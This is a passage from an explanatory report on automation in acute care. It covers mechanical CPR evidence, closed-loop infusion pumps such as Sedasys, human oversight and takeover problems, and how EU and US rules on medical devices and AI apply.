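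*Mechanical versus manual chest compressions for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Tang, Gu and Wang, 2015) combined five trials with 12,510 patients. Machines restarted hearts about as often as manual compressions did (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). The relative risk of leaving hospital with good brain function was 0.80 (0.61 to 1.04). If 80 of every 1,000 patients had this outcome with manual compressions, the confidence interval implies that between 49 and 83 would with a machine. The results are therefore compatible with meaningful harm or, at most, a very small benefit, although they varied a good deal between trials.

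Several things could explain why steadier compressions didn't save more people. Fitting the machine interrupts compressions at the worst time. Trained crews can take turns, so manual compressions in these trials may have been much better than those of one exhausted rescuer. And by the time an ambulance arrives, the brain may have gone without blood too long for better compressions to help. The quality of compressions probably didn't determine whether these patients lived.

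The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines advise against routine use of chest-compression machines. According to Flint (2025), in *AHA vs. Mechanical CPR Devices in Cardiac Arrest*, they make exceptions where staff can't keep up good manual compressions or would be in danger, as in a moving ambulance. EMS1 notes that this continues the 2020 position, but it still annoyed ambulance crews. EMS1's *Hold your horses, not the chest compressions* objects that many crews have seen more hearts restart with the machines.

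*Mechanical CPR devices compared to manual CPR during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that in a trial by Hallstrom and colleagues, 29.5% of patients treated with a chest-compression machine were alive after four hours, compared with 28.5% of those given manual compressions. But only 3.1% of the machine group left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of the manual group. The researchers stopped the trial early. Ambulance crews would not have seen this difference, because they usually hand patients over before anyone knows how well they will recover.

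There is much less evidence on cardiac arrests inside hospitals. *Mechanical versus manual cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR)*, a review of earlier reviews, found only two that covered arrests in hospital, and in the larger one 2% of patients had mechanical compressions. *Mechanical versus Manual Chest Compressions for Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Emergency Department* (Vafaei, Kashani and Heidari, 2026) reports more restarted hearts and better early survival with a machine. But the study took place in one department, assigned patients by time instead of at random, and didn't record brain function, the outcome on which the machines did worst in the ambulance trials. A ward team also needs a machine less than two paramedics in a moving vehicle do, because it has more people to share the compressions.

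## Automated sedation and infusion pumps that set the dose

A pump under closed-loop control adjusts the drug dose to the patient's response without a clinician approving each change, whereas a chest-compression machine keeps to its set rate and depth however the patient responds.

The case for letting a pump set the dose is strong. A patient in intensive care can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022, *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*). If ten infusions each needed a decision every five minutes, the nurse would have to make 120 decisions an hour. In practice, nurses adjust pumps much less often, and blood pressure or blood sugar can change a lot between checks.

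*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year and cause over 700 deaths. A drug given into a vein acts fast, which leaves little time to correct an error. A 2023 scoping review, *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, lists automatic monitoring and dose adjustment among the remedies researchers have suggested for wrong infusion rates.

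### How a closed loop works

Suppose a patient with a severe infection has dangerously low blood pressure, and a pump gives him noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The figures are invented.

1. A doctor sets the target, an average blood pressure of 65 (in millimetres of mercury, the usual unit).
2. A sensor in an artery measures the pressure.
3. Once a minute, a program called the controller compares the reading with the target. For each unit below 65 it raises the infusion rate by 0.002 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and for each unit above 65 it lowers the rate by the same amount.
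4. The pump delivers the new rate.
5. Limits restrict the controller. It can change the rate by no more than 0.02 at a time, and the rate can never exceed 0.3.
6. If the sensor fails, the pump goes into its fallback, which is to keep the last rate and call a nurse.

The infusion is running at 0.100 when the pressure falls to 55.

| Minute | Reading | Change in rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | +0.020 | 0.120 |
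| 1 | 60 | +0.010 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 64 | +0.002 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 67 | −0.004 | 0.128 |

The controller changes the dose in small steps because the drug takes time to work. With steps five times as large and no limit, the controller would have doubled the infusion rate after the first reading. Blood pressure would probably have overshot its target, the controller would have cut the dose sharply, and the pressure could have kept swinging up and down.

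The limits matter most when the sensor is wrong. Suppose it slips in minute 4 and shows 40, although the patient's real pressure is still about 65. Without a limit on each step, the controller would add 0.05 a minute and reach the maximum rate at its fourth adjustment. The limit delays this until the ninth adjustment, which gives a nurse five more minutes to notice. A better fallback would also hold the rate after a sudden drop of 27 units. But heavy bleeding can cause the same drop, and holding the rate would then keep the pump from giving more of the drug while the patient's pressure collapsed.

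Even when every part works, a pump can mask slow bleeding, as in the earlier example of the out-of-the-loop problem. The blood pressure might stay at 65 while the infusion rate rises from 0.12 to 0.28, so the display should show the dose as clearly as the pressure.

### Sedasys could give less of the drug but not more

The best-known machine of this kind in hospitals was Sedasys, made by Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel) or an examination of the gullet and stomach. In the United States, giving propofol for these examinations normally required an anaesthetist or a specialised nurse. Sedasys was meant to let the examining doctor and an ordinary nurse sedate the patient without either.

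The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how the machine and the team divided the work.

| Situation | What Sedasys did | What it left to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sedation | Calculated a first dose, gave it over three minutes, then continued at the chosen rate | Choosing the rate |
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow, and raised it again at 88% | Checking the patient |
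| Early warning, such as blood oxygen of 92% | Paused the drug, then restarted it at a lower rate when the warning cleared | Checking the patient |
| Breathing stopped or blood oxygen very low | Stopped the drug | Opening the airway, restarting the drug |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm | Deciding what to do about the drug |
| Patient in discomfort | Nothing | Raising the rate or pressing a button for an extra dose |

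Sedasys also tested whether the patient was awake. A handset vibrated while a voice asked them to squeeze it, and if they didn't respond, the machine restricted increases in the dose.

Sedasys was therefore only half a closed loop. It could reduce the drug by itself and inform the team afterwards, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale, but only a person could increase it. This makes sense for propofol, because wrongly reducing the dose leaves the patient uncomfortable until someone corrects it, whereas too much can stop the patient's breathing. The designers also kept the machine from reacting to low blood pressure, because the cause may be a fainting reflex, and reducing propofol might not be the right treatment for that.

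The team could still bypass much of this protection with the button for an extra dose. It worked even when the patient had stopped breathing, although the machine displayed a warning. One press gave 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, which would take more than three minutes to deliver at the highest permitted starting rate. The only limit the machine enforced was a 90-second wait between presses. Teams used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol.

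### A trial that compared two drugs

The company tested Sedasys on 1,000 patients at eight US centres in 2007. It randomly assigned 496 to Sedasys and 504 to the usual sedation, in which a nurse gave midazolam and an opioid by hand. The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. These are the FDA's figures for the patients who had colonoscopies:

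| Outcome | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Patients with low blood oxygen | 5% | 15% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Two centres with unusually high scores accounted for about four fifths of the total in the usual-sedation group, but the difference remained significant without them. The difference for the stomach examinations was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.315).

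The two groups in the trial received different drugs, so it doesn't show that a machine controls a drug better than a person does. Propofol wears off faster than midazolam, so the patients who received it would probably have recovered sooner even if an anaesthetist had given it by hand. A fair test of automatic control would have used propofol in both groups.

Extra oxygen may also explain part of the result. Both groups received at least 2 litres a minute, but Sedasys increased the flow to as much as 12 litres when a patient's blood oxygen fell. Patients in the two groups stopped breathing about equally often. Extra oxygen keeps blood oxygen up for longer during a pause in breathing, so the machine may have been better at delaying the effects of these pauses than at preventing them. That delay is still useful, but a hospital could get it from a device that controls only the oxygen.

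Twelve patients in the Sedasys group (2.4%) and five in the other group (1.0%) became more deeply sedated than intended. Some didn't respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. The difference between the groups might be due to chance (p is about 0.08 by a simple test). The FDA still had good reason to worry about the 2.4%, because the teams caring for such patients would have no training in general anaesthesia.

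None of the 496 Sedasys patients died or had to stay in hospital, but that result is still compatible with such events happening in up to about one in 165 patients. The trial also took place in much easier conditions than acute care, since it excluded emergencies and nearly all the patients were healthy or had only mild disease.

### Refusal, approval and withdrawal from sale

In May 2009, the FDA's expert panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions. All ten members wanted one person whose only job was to monitor the patient and the machine. The panel also had doubts about the trial, including its use of an oxygen score instead of a measure of harm to patients.

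Anaesthetists objected that propofol can turn moderate sedation into general anaesthesia within minutes. Unlike midazolam and opioids, propofol has no antidote, so if a patient stops breathing, someone has to keep the airway open until the drug wears off. Anaesthetists also earned money from the work Sedasys was meant to take over, which was a reason to examine their argument carefully but didn't make it wrong.

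The FDA's device centre largely agreed with the anaesthetists and refused approval despite the panel's vote. It considered the episodes of deep sedation a safety problem and found the proposed training inadequate because nobody had tested whether it prepared teams to rescue patients. The company appealed through a rarely used process, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* and its related coverage.

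The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had mild disease. The person in charge of sedation had to have special training and no part in the examination itself, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site for emergencies. The company also had to run two studies that might allow the FDA to lift the last condition:

- In a study of 866 patients, observers would record whether the team responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the condition in place.
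- In a study of 7,430 patients, researchers would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue someone. Two rescues would keep the condition in place, and so would one if poor training had caused it.

These studies would have tested the machine and its supervisors together. That is the right approach, because a correct alarm from the pump protects the patient only if someone acts on it.

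Johnson & Johnson announced a limited launch from 2014 in *FDA grants premarket approval PMA for the SEDASYS system for healthy patients*. The company stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, after poor sales. Poor sales don't show that the machine was unsafe. The staffing conditions probably hurt sales, because a clinic that still had to pay for an anaesthesia professional on site would save much less by buying a machine to replace one.

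### Staying on target is not the same as recovering

Other researchers have compared automatic with manual control more directly, using the same drug in both groups. Randomised trials have generally found that closed-loop systems keep the depth of anaesthesia near its target for more of the time than clinicians do by hand. Smaller trials of blood pressure control during surgery have had similar results. These findings are unsurprising, because the machine checks the patient every few seconds.

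But time on target measures only control, and the goal is for patients to survive and recover. Suppose a nurse keeps a patient's blood pressure in range for 80% of a ten-hour period and a pump does so for 95%. If the pressure is slightly low, at 62 mmHg, during the nurse's two hours out of range, the patient will probably be fine. If the pump's half-hour out of range includes ten minutes at 35 mmHg, the patient may suffer brain damage, even though the pump kept the pressure in range for longer.

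The target itself may also be wrong, in which case a pump can harm patients even if it holds the target perfectly. Intensive care doctors used to aim for near-normal blood sugar in very sick patients, until the NICE-SUGAR trial of about 6,000 patients, published in 2009, found more deaths with this strict target than with a looser one.

Most trials of closed-loop anaesthesia have been too small to detect differences in serious complications. If a pump reduced the rate of a complication from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Detecting an equally small increase would take a trial of similar size. The evidence supports the claim that machines can keep a measurement steadier than people can, but the effect on patients remains uncertain.

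### An autonomous insulin pump in intensive care

The Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM) project studied what would happen if intensive care staff worked with a pump that set its own doses. Researchers and clinicians from Derby carried it out with NHS Digital, a health service body, and a programme at the University of York funded it. The team analysed an imaginary case and did not build a pump. The patient was a 68-year-old man with diabetes, pneumonia and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) who needed insulin.

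Sujan and colleagues adapted a six-level scale for self-driving cars, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). The project compared three versions of the case:

| Level | Checks before the infusion | Control of the insulin dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand and programs the pump | Nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate |
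| 2 | Pump checks barcodes, programs itself and starts | Pump follows a standard protocol, and asks the nurse to step in if known facts about the patient make it unsuitable |
| 5 | As at level 2 | Pump measures blood sugar continuously, learns how the patient responds and adjusts the rate within limits |

The label "level 5" is misleading. A level 5 car needs no driver under any conditions, but this pump hands over to a nurse when it can't control the patient's blood sugar. A car that did the same would be level 3 or 4. A hospital manager who knew only the label might think the pump needed no nurse nearby.

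Most US hospitals cannot reach even level 2, because it depends on a link between the pump and the patient's electronic record. Only 9% to 15% of them have that link, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*.

To look for hazards, the researchers divided giving an infusion into steps and, with an anaesthetist, a nurse and a pharmacist, considered how a person could get each step wrong. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* also names functional resonance analysis, which examines how ordinary variations in one task affect others. This is useful because people often keep a ward running by departing from the official procedure. Nurses told the researchers that they sometimes gave an urgent drug before the doctor had written the prescription, and chased the doctor for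 it later. A pump that could not start without an electronic order would prevent this. The researchers suggested that nurses should be able to override the block, with reminders to the doctor until the order arrives.

### Handover, awareness and blame

When the pump can't handle a situation, a person has to take over. The pump's designers must decide when it should hand over, whom it should alert, what information it should give them and how. A hospital educator gave Sujan and colleagues an example of how hard the timing is. The plan is to give 1 to 2 millilitres of insulin an hour, up to a maximum of 4. The pump has reached 4, but the patient's blood sugar is still 25 (several times the normal level) and hasn't fallen after 15 minutes. The educator asked whether the pump should go to 6, 8 or 12 before it detected a problem.

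If the line is leaking, the patient gets little insulin, so raising the rate has little effect. If the pump has reached 12 by the time the nurse finds and repairs the leak, the patient suddenly receives three times the intended maximum, and his blood sugar can fall low enough to kill him. Handing control to the nurse at 4 would have prevented this, but a pump that alerts the nurse whenever blood sugar is slow to respond would soon become another source of alarms.

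The interviews also suggested that automatic dosing would save nurses little time. An intensive care nurse said she checked and adjusted her pumps while assessing the patient, so the machine would "probably only free up seconds". During those seconds she also talks to the patient and notices things that no blood sugar sensor measures. Sujan and colleagues found a similar concern in research on ships controlled from the shore, where operators can no longer feel the vessel move.

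Participants in the interview study expected the pump's records to make incidents easier to reconstruct, but the interviews also raised the concern that blame might shift to clinicians. This concern is reasonable because a log could show that an alarm sounded for three minutes before the nurse came, but probably not that she was helping another patient to breathe. The study concluded that investigations of such incidents should also involve the developers and AI experts.

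The study's 26 participants were 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four regulators and four former patients. The staff and patients all came from one English hospital. As in the crash cart design studies, all the participants were discussing a machine they had to imagine.

### The Zurich rule for dividing control

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, proposed a general rule for deciding how much control a machine should have. The researchers, based in Zurich, first observed intensive care staff for 30 morning shifts and identified six main tasks. They then surveyed 19 data scientists in three rounds and interviewed 25 doctors and 36 nurses. Their scale has four levels:

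- Level 1: AI doesn't improve human performance
- Level 2: AI helps, but the work always needs a person
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but a person makes it more reliable
- Level 4: AI does the task without human input, and people deal with faults

| Task | Level the data scientists chose | Agreement in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% |
| Documenting care | 3 | 90.1% |
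| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% |
| Prescribing drugs or treatment | 2 | 90.1% |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 90.1% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% |

The clinicians largely agreed. One doctor said that a system that started a treatment by itself would be "too dangerous". Nurses and doctors were willing to hand over monitoring, but only to a very reliable system. One nurse complained that having to keep checking their existing AI systems doubled the work.

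The agreement among the data scientists is weaker than it looks. The paper reports 19 participants and no dropouts, but the percentages fit 11 answers. One person counts as 9.1%, whereas one in 19 would be 5.3%. If there were only 11 answers, support for fully automatic monitoring rose from seven people to eight between the second and third rounds, which was just enough to pass the researchers' 70% threshold for consensus.

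A closed-loop pump combines two of these tasks, monitoring the patient and changing his treatment. The participants would hand over the monitoring completely, but not the treatment changes. One way to reconcile these answers is for a doctor to choose the drug, the target and the highest dose, and for the pump to vary the rate within those bounds. The doctor who objected to a machine starting a treatment might accept this, although the study didn't ask about such a pump.

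The Zurich rule depends on whether the machine is reliable and whether clinicians can interpret, predict and control what it does. If the machine is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical concerns, the researchers recommend level 4. A less reliable machine can work at level 2 or 3 if clinicians can interpret its results, or if someone else is accountable for them. If a machine is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians are accountable for its results, the hospital should keep it at level 1 or not use it.

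Bienefeld and colleagues argue that, under this rule, it may be safer to let an opaque machine work alone if it is reliable enough, although people often assume that such a machine needs closer human supervision. A nurse who can't tell a good dose from a bad one adds little by approving the machine's doses, and she may wrongly reject a good one. It is also unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she couldn't check.

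The researchers describe near-perfect reliability as human level or above, but the estimate of 237 million errors a year shows that human level isn't near perfect. A pump that matched an average nurse could still harm many patients. Reliability also depends on the patients. Sedasys could have worked almost perfectly in healthy adults and still been dangerous in someone with sepsis. A hospital would need data on patients like its own before it moved a pump to level 4.

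### Whether a supervising clinician makes the pump safe

Clinician supervision, the usual answer to these worries, depends on the clinician noticing a fault, understanding it and still having the skill to take over. The out-of-the-loop problem gives reasons to doubt each of these.

Much of the evidence comes from driving and aviation. In one experiment described by Sujan and colleagues, people who used an automated car for a week spent most of their time reading or on their phones, even though they had learned about its limitations. In another, drivers needed up to 8 seconds to regain full control, enough to travel more than 200 metres on a motorway. A nurse usually has more time than a driver, but may be at another bed and has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and what the pump is doing.

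The study of pilots is more informative about skill. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a nurse who works with an autonomous pump may remember how to change the rate but be slow to recognise that it is wrong.

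More reliable machines make this problem worse. Suppose each pump has a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, and a nurse looks after one patient with ten pumps for a 12-hour shift. The nurse would see such a fault about once in 830 shifts, or once in more than five years. In a unit with 16 such patients, one would happen about every 26 days, and most of the nurses who had to respond would never have dealt with one before.

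Supporters of closed-loop control can reply that a well-designed pump doesn't rely on constant attention. Dose limits restrict how much harm the pump can do before anyone arrives. In the noradrenaline example, the limit on each step gave the nurse five extra minutes. But the overall maximum, like the fixed limits on ordinary pumps, rules out only doses that would be too high for any patient.

Alarms can call the nurse back, especially if they sound before the patient is in danger, as the early warnings on Sedasys did. But alarm fatigue limits their value. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive care worker can hear over 1,000 alarms in a shift. An alarm also can't help if the sensor gives a false reading that looks normal.

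Practice can preserve skills that nurses might otherwise lose when they supervise a pump. The results from the pilots suggest that nurses should practise diagnosing faults rather than just operating the pump by hand, for example in simulations where the sensor slips or a line leaks. The SAM researchers also proposed a specialist nurse for autonomous systems. In the unit with a fault every 26 days, a specialist who reviewed every case would learn in a few months what most of her colleagues would take decades to see. The other nurses would still need training because she couldn't always be on duty. The FDA's objection to the first Sedasys training plan applies here too, because somebody has to test whether trained staff actually rescue patients.

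The most dependable protection is a fallback that keeps the patient safe for a while without anyone's help. Whether one exists depends on the drug. If an insulin pump stops, the patient's blood sugar usually rises slowly enough for a nurse to respond, whereas continuing at the last rate could make it fall dangerously low. A propofol pump should also stop, but a patient who isn't breathing still needs someone to open his airway at once. A noradrenaline pump has to continue at the last rate, even though that rate may soon be wrong, because stopping can make the blood pressure collapse within minutes. Hospitals could therefore give an insulin pump more freedom than a noradrenaline pump, even though blood pressure changes faster than blood sugar and a patient on noradrenaline has more to gain from a machine that adjusts the dose every minute.

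## What regulators require of human control

The law partly determines how much autonomy a hospital can give a pump. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and the FDA regulates a machine or program only if it counts as a medical device. Neither approach sets a maximum level of autonomy, and both focus on the manufacturer's duties, leaving much of bedside use to the hospital.

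### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the AI Act governs human oversight. The amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers do five things. The table illustrates these with a pump that adjusts noradrenaline.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the pump |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | The nurse knows that the pump can't tell bleeding from a slipped sensor |
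| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers how a steady blood pressure can hide a problem |
| Interpret the output correctly | She recognises a rising dose as a possible sign of bleeding |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can set the dose herself |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can switch off the automatic control while the drug keeps flowing |

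The words "safe state" in the last row matter because a stop button that also cut off a patient's noradrenaline could kill them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. A pump may change the dose and then inform the nurse, as long as the nurse can intervene. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article doesn't specify how quickly a nurse must be able to respond or how many pumps one nurse may supervise.

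The power to override also applies to machines that stop people from acting. For example, a camera system that uses machine learning might detect a possible vial swap and lock the syringe. If the system is high-risk, its overseer should normally be able to override the lock. The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a maker could argue for an exception, but an exception would be hard to justify for a detector that raises many false alarms.

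The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because people can be aware of the bias and still show it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan did. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the law for relying on human oversight without evidence that it works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a related concern, that people judge AI decisions poorly partly because they can't always see how a model reached them.

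The first objection is too sweeping, since staff on the simulated labour ward refused most of the bad suggestions. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers have to catch. The FDA did set such a standard in the studies it ordered for Sedasys.

Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also follow the maker's instructions, but they are free to organise their own staff. A hospital can therefore decide whether the bedside nurse, a doctor or a specialist elsewhere in the building is responsible for the override. A nurse with six other patients may have the authority to override the pump but no time to do it. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty of support, though the Act sets no staffing ratio.

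### Which hospital machines count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions for AI in regulated products, and a system has to meet both:

1. The AI is itself a product under one of the EU's listed product laws, or is a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

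The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the first condition in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever the maker intended it for. In a delivery robot, software that detects people and stops the robot would be a safety component, while software that picks the quickest corridor usually would not. The European Commission gives a similar example, a vision system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near.

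Whether a medical device meets the second condition depends on its risk class, which runs from I (lowest) to III. According to a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells, AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk because an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine them. Most class I devices are not high-risk. Device law puts closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators in class III.

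The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how device law and the AI Act fit together. A manufacturer goes through the assessment that device law already requires, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

Hospitals that build their own devices can fall outside this system. Hogan Lovells notes that in-house devices don't count as high-risk under this route unless a notified body assesses them. A teaching hospital could therefore write software to advise its nurses and use it without meeting Article 14, while a company selling the same software might have to comply. The hospital may know its patients and staff better, but it gets less outside scrutiny.

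The Act's definition of AI leaves a further gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and the Act's introduction excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The noradrenaline controller described earlier raises the dose by a fixed amount for each unit that blood pressure is below target, so it would probably not count as AI. The imaginary insulin pump would, because it learns how each patient responds. Both change the dose of a dangerous drug without a clinician's approval, and a nurse could lose track of either. Article 14 would apply only to the pump, although device law still covers both.

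Some software is high-risk by another route. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, among them the triage of emergency patients.

### The dates, and a dispute over medical devices

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

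Older models can remain exempt for much longer. If a company sells the first unit of a pump in July 2028 and never significantly changes the design, it can keep selling new units of that model without meeting the high-risk rules. For systems intended for public authorities, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The rules for a publicly owned hospital's pumps could therefore depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but it also gives companies a reason to finish a design before the deadline and then leave it unchanged.

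These rules nearly stopped applying directly to medical devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. In the end, makers must satisfy both the Act and device law. The industry body MedTech Europe complained about this outcome and now hopes for relief from the revision of device law.

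Under the compromise, Article 14's human oversight requirements could still be limited for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching duties under the AI Act. It can limit the duties in Article 14, among others, but not those in Article 26. A manufacturer could therefore end up following device law on human oversight, while the hospital would still have to assign a competent overseer under the AI Act.

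The European Parliament's health committee also wants to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. But it wants medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This would make sense if the rules dealt with staffing and training, which device makers can't control.

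Machinery did move to Section B, and a hospital delivery robot probably counts as machinery. The Commission must amend machinery law by 2 August 2028 to place equivalent requirements on manufacturers. But the provisions it must copy don't include Article 26, so a hospital with a high-risk delivery robot would apparently have no duty under the AI Act to assign a trained person to oversee it. These rules largely don't cover the work of staff who free stuck robots and unload them at the laboratory.

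### When US decision software escapes regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from a patient's body.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
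- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition relies on the clinician as the safeguard. It requires that clinicians be able to check the program's reasoning but can't ensure that they do, so a program may meet the condition and still lead them into errors.

The FDA doesn't accept this safeguard when a decision is time-critical, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis. Software that warns of a stroke or another immediate threat to life is therefore still regulated as a device. This interpretation comes from FDA guidance rather than the statute itself, and guidance is easier to change. The interpretation fits the trauma experiment fairly well, since clinicians there often moved on before the recommendation appeared.

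In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency calls this enforcement discretion, which means the software may still legally be a device.

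Spitzer and colleagues found that lists of possible diagnoses increased the risk of following wrong advice from a language model. This casts doubt on the older approach's plausible assumption that a list makes clinicians think more carefully. Allowing a single recommendation may therefore reduce safety only slightly in itself. A more serious risk is that the maker wrongly decides that only one option is appropriate. For example, a program that recommends the standard antibiotic would be wrong for a patient whose allergy is missing from the record.

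### Rules for machines that adjust treatment

The exemption doesn't cover a self-adjusting pump, which reads signals from the patient's body and acts on them. The FDA published separate guidance for such machines in 2023, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. In it, the FDA asks makers to consider how patients differ in their response to treatment, what happens when a sensor fails, and how the device should fall back to a safer mode. The agency also treats complacency, lost awareness and declining skill among users as hazards to address in design and training.

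The main international standard is IEC 60601-1-10, first published in 2007 and amended since. It sets requirements for developing closed-loop controllers, whereas IEC/TR 60601-4-1 offers guidance on autonomy in general. The maker has to specify how the controller should respond, for example when the target changes or something disturbs the patient's condition, and then test whether it responds that way. The standard also covers the fallback mode and the information the operator needs.

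These documents address faults such as sensor failure, which Article 14 mentions only in general terms. For a noradrenaline pump, an engineer has to decide whether it keeps its last rate after a sensor fails, for how long, and what alarm the nurse hears. Adding a stop button doesn't settle any of these decisions. But the FDA guidance isn't binding, and the standard can't specify the right blood pressure for each patient.

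The FDA generally does not tell hospitals how to practise medicine, but it can attach conditions to a device's approval, as it did with Sedasys. Within any such conditions, the hospital decides which patients go on the pump and how many of them each nurse looks after.

### A cart, a delivery robot and a pump

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to three machines. The cart appears twice because the law treats a lamp used to answer a question differently from one used to recommend a dose.

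| Machine | European Union | United States | Main choices left to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart that lights a drawer when asked | Probably not high-risk | Crash carts are class I devices, usually with no FDA review before sale | Who may command it, who keeps its list of contents correct |
| Cart that lights a drawer when a dose is due | Probably not AI if it only runs a fixed timer, but device law may apply | Software probably a device, because the decision is time-critical | Who responds to the light, who logs each dose |
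| Delivery robot | Probably machinery, and high-risk if learned software keeps it from hitting people | Usually not a medical device, but workplace safety law applies | Where it may drive, who loads it and who helps when it gets stuck |
| Self-adjusting pump | Class III device, with Article 14 on top if the controller is high-risk AI | Medical device, with closed-loop guidance and standard | Patients, targets, staffing and practice in taking over |

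The two carts show how differently US and EU laws classify machines. In the United States, the timer faces more regulation because it advises on an urgent treatment, although anyone in the room can check its prompts against a clock. In the European Union, the timer probably falls outside the AI Act because it is simple. If a company replaced it with software that learned from past resuscitations when to prompt the team, the nurse would see the same lamp, but a notified body might have to examine how she could override the software.

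The delivery robot gets the least medical regulation, which is reasonable while it carries gloves and can stop safely. But the rules don't adjust well to how the hospital uses it. For example, a robot that delivers urgent blood samples late can still meet every collision requirement.

The pump faces the strictest rules in both places. Those rules can require it to stay within its limits and sound an alarm when it needs attention. Whether the nurse who responds can tell a slipped sensor from a bleeding patient depends mostly on the hospital, and neither law routinely requires the hospital to test whether nurses can do this.

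### Who takes the blame

When such a system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even though they barely controlled it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash, except that the operator protects the technology rather than the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to take over flying an aircraft they had been supervising. One pilot kept raising the nose until the plane stalled. This was a serious error, but Elish objects to accounts that treat it as the whole cause. The automation had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, then returned control to them when those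 conditions arose.

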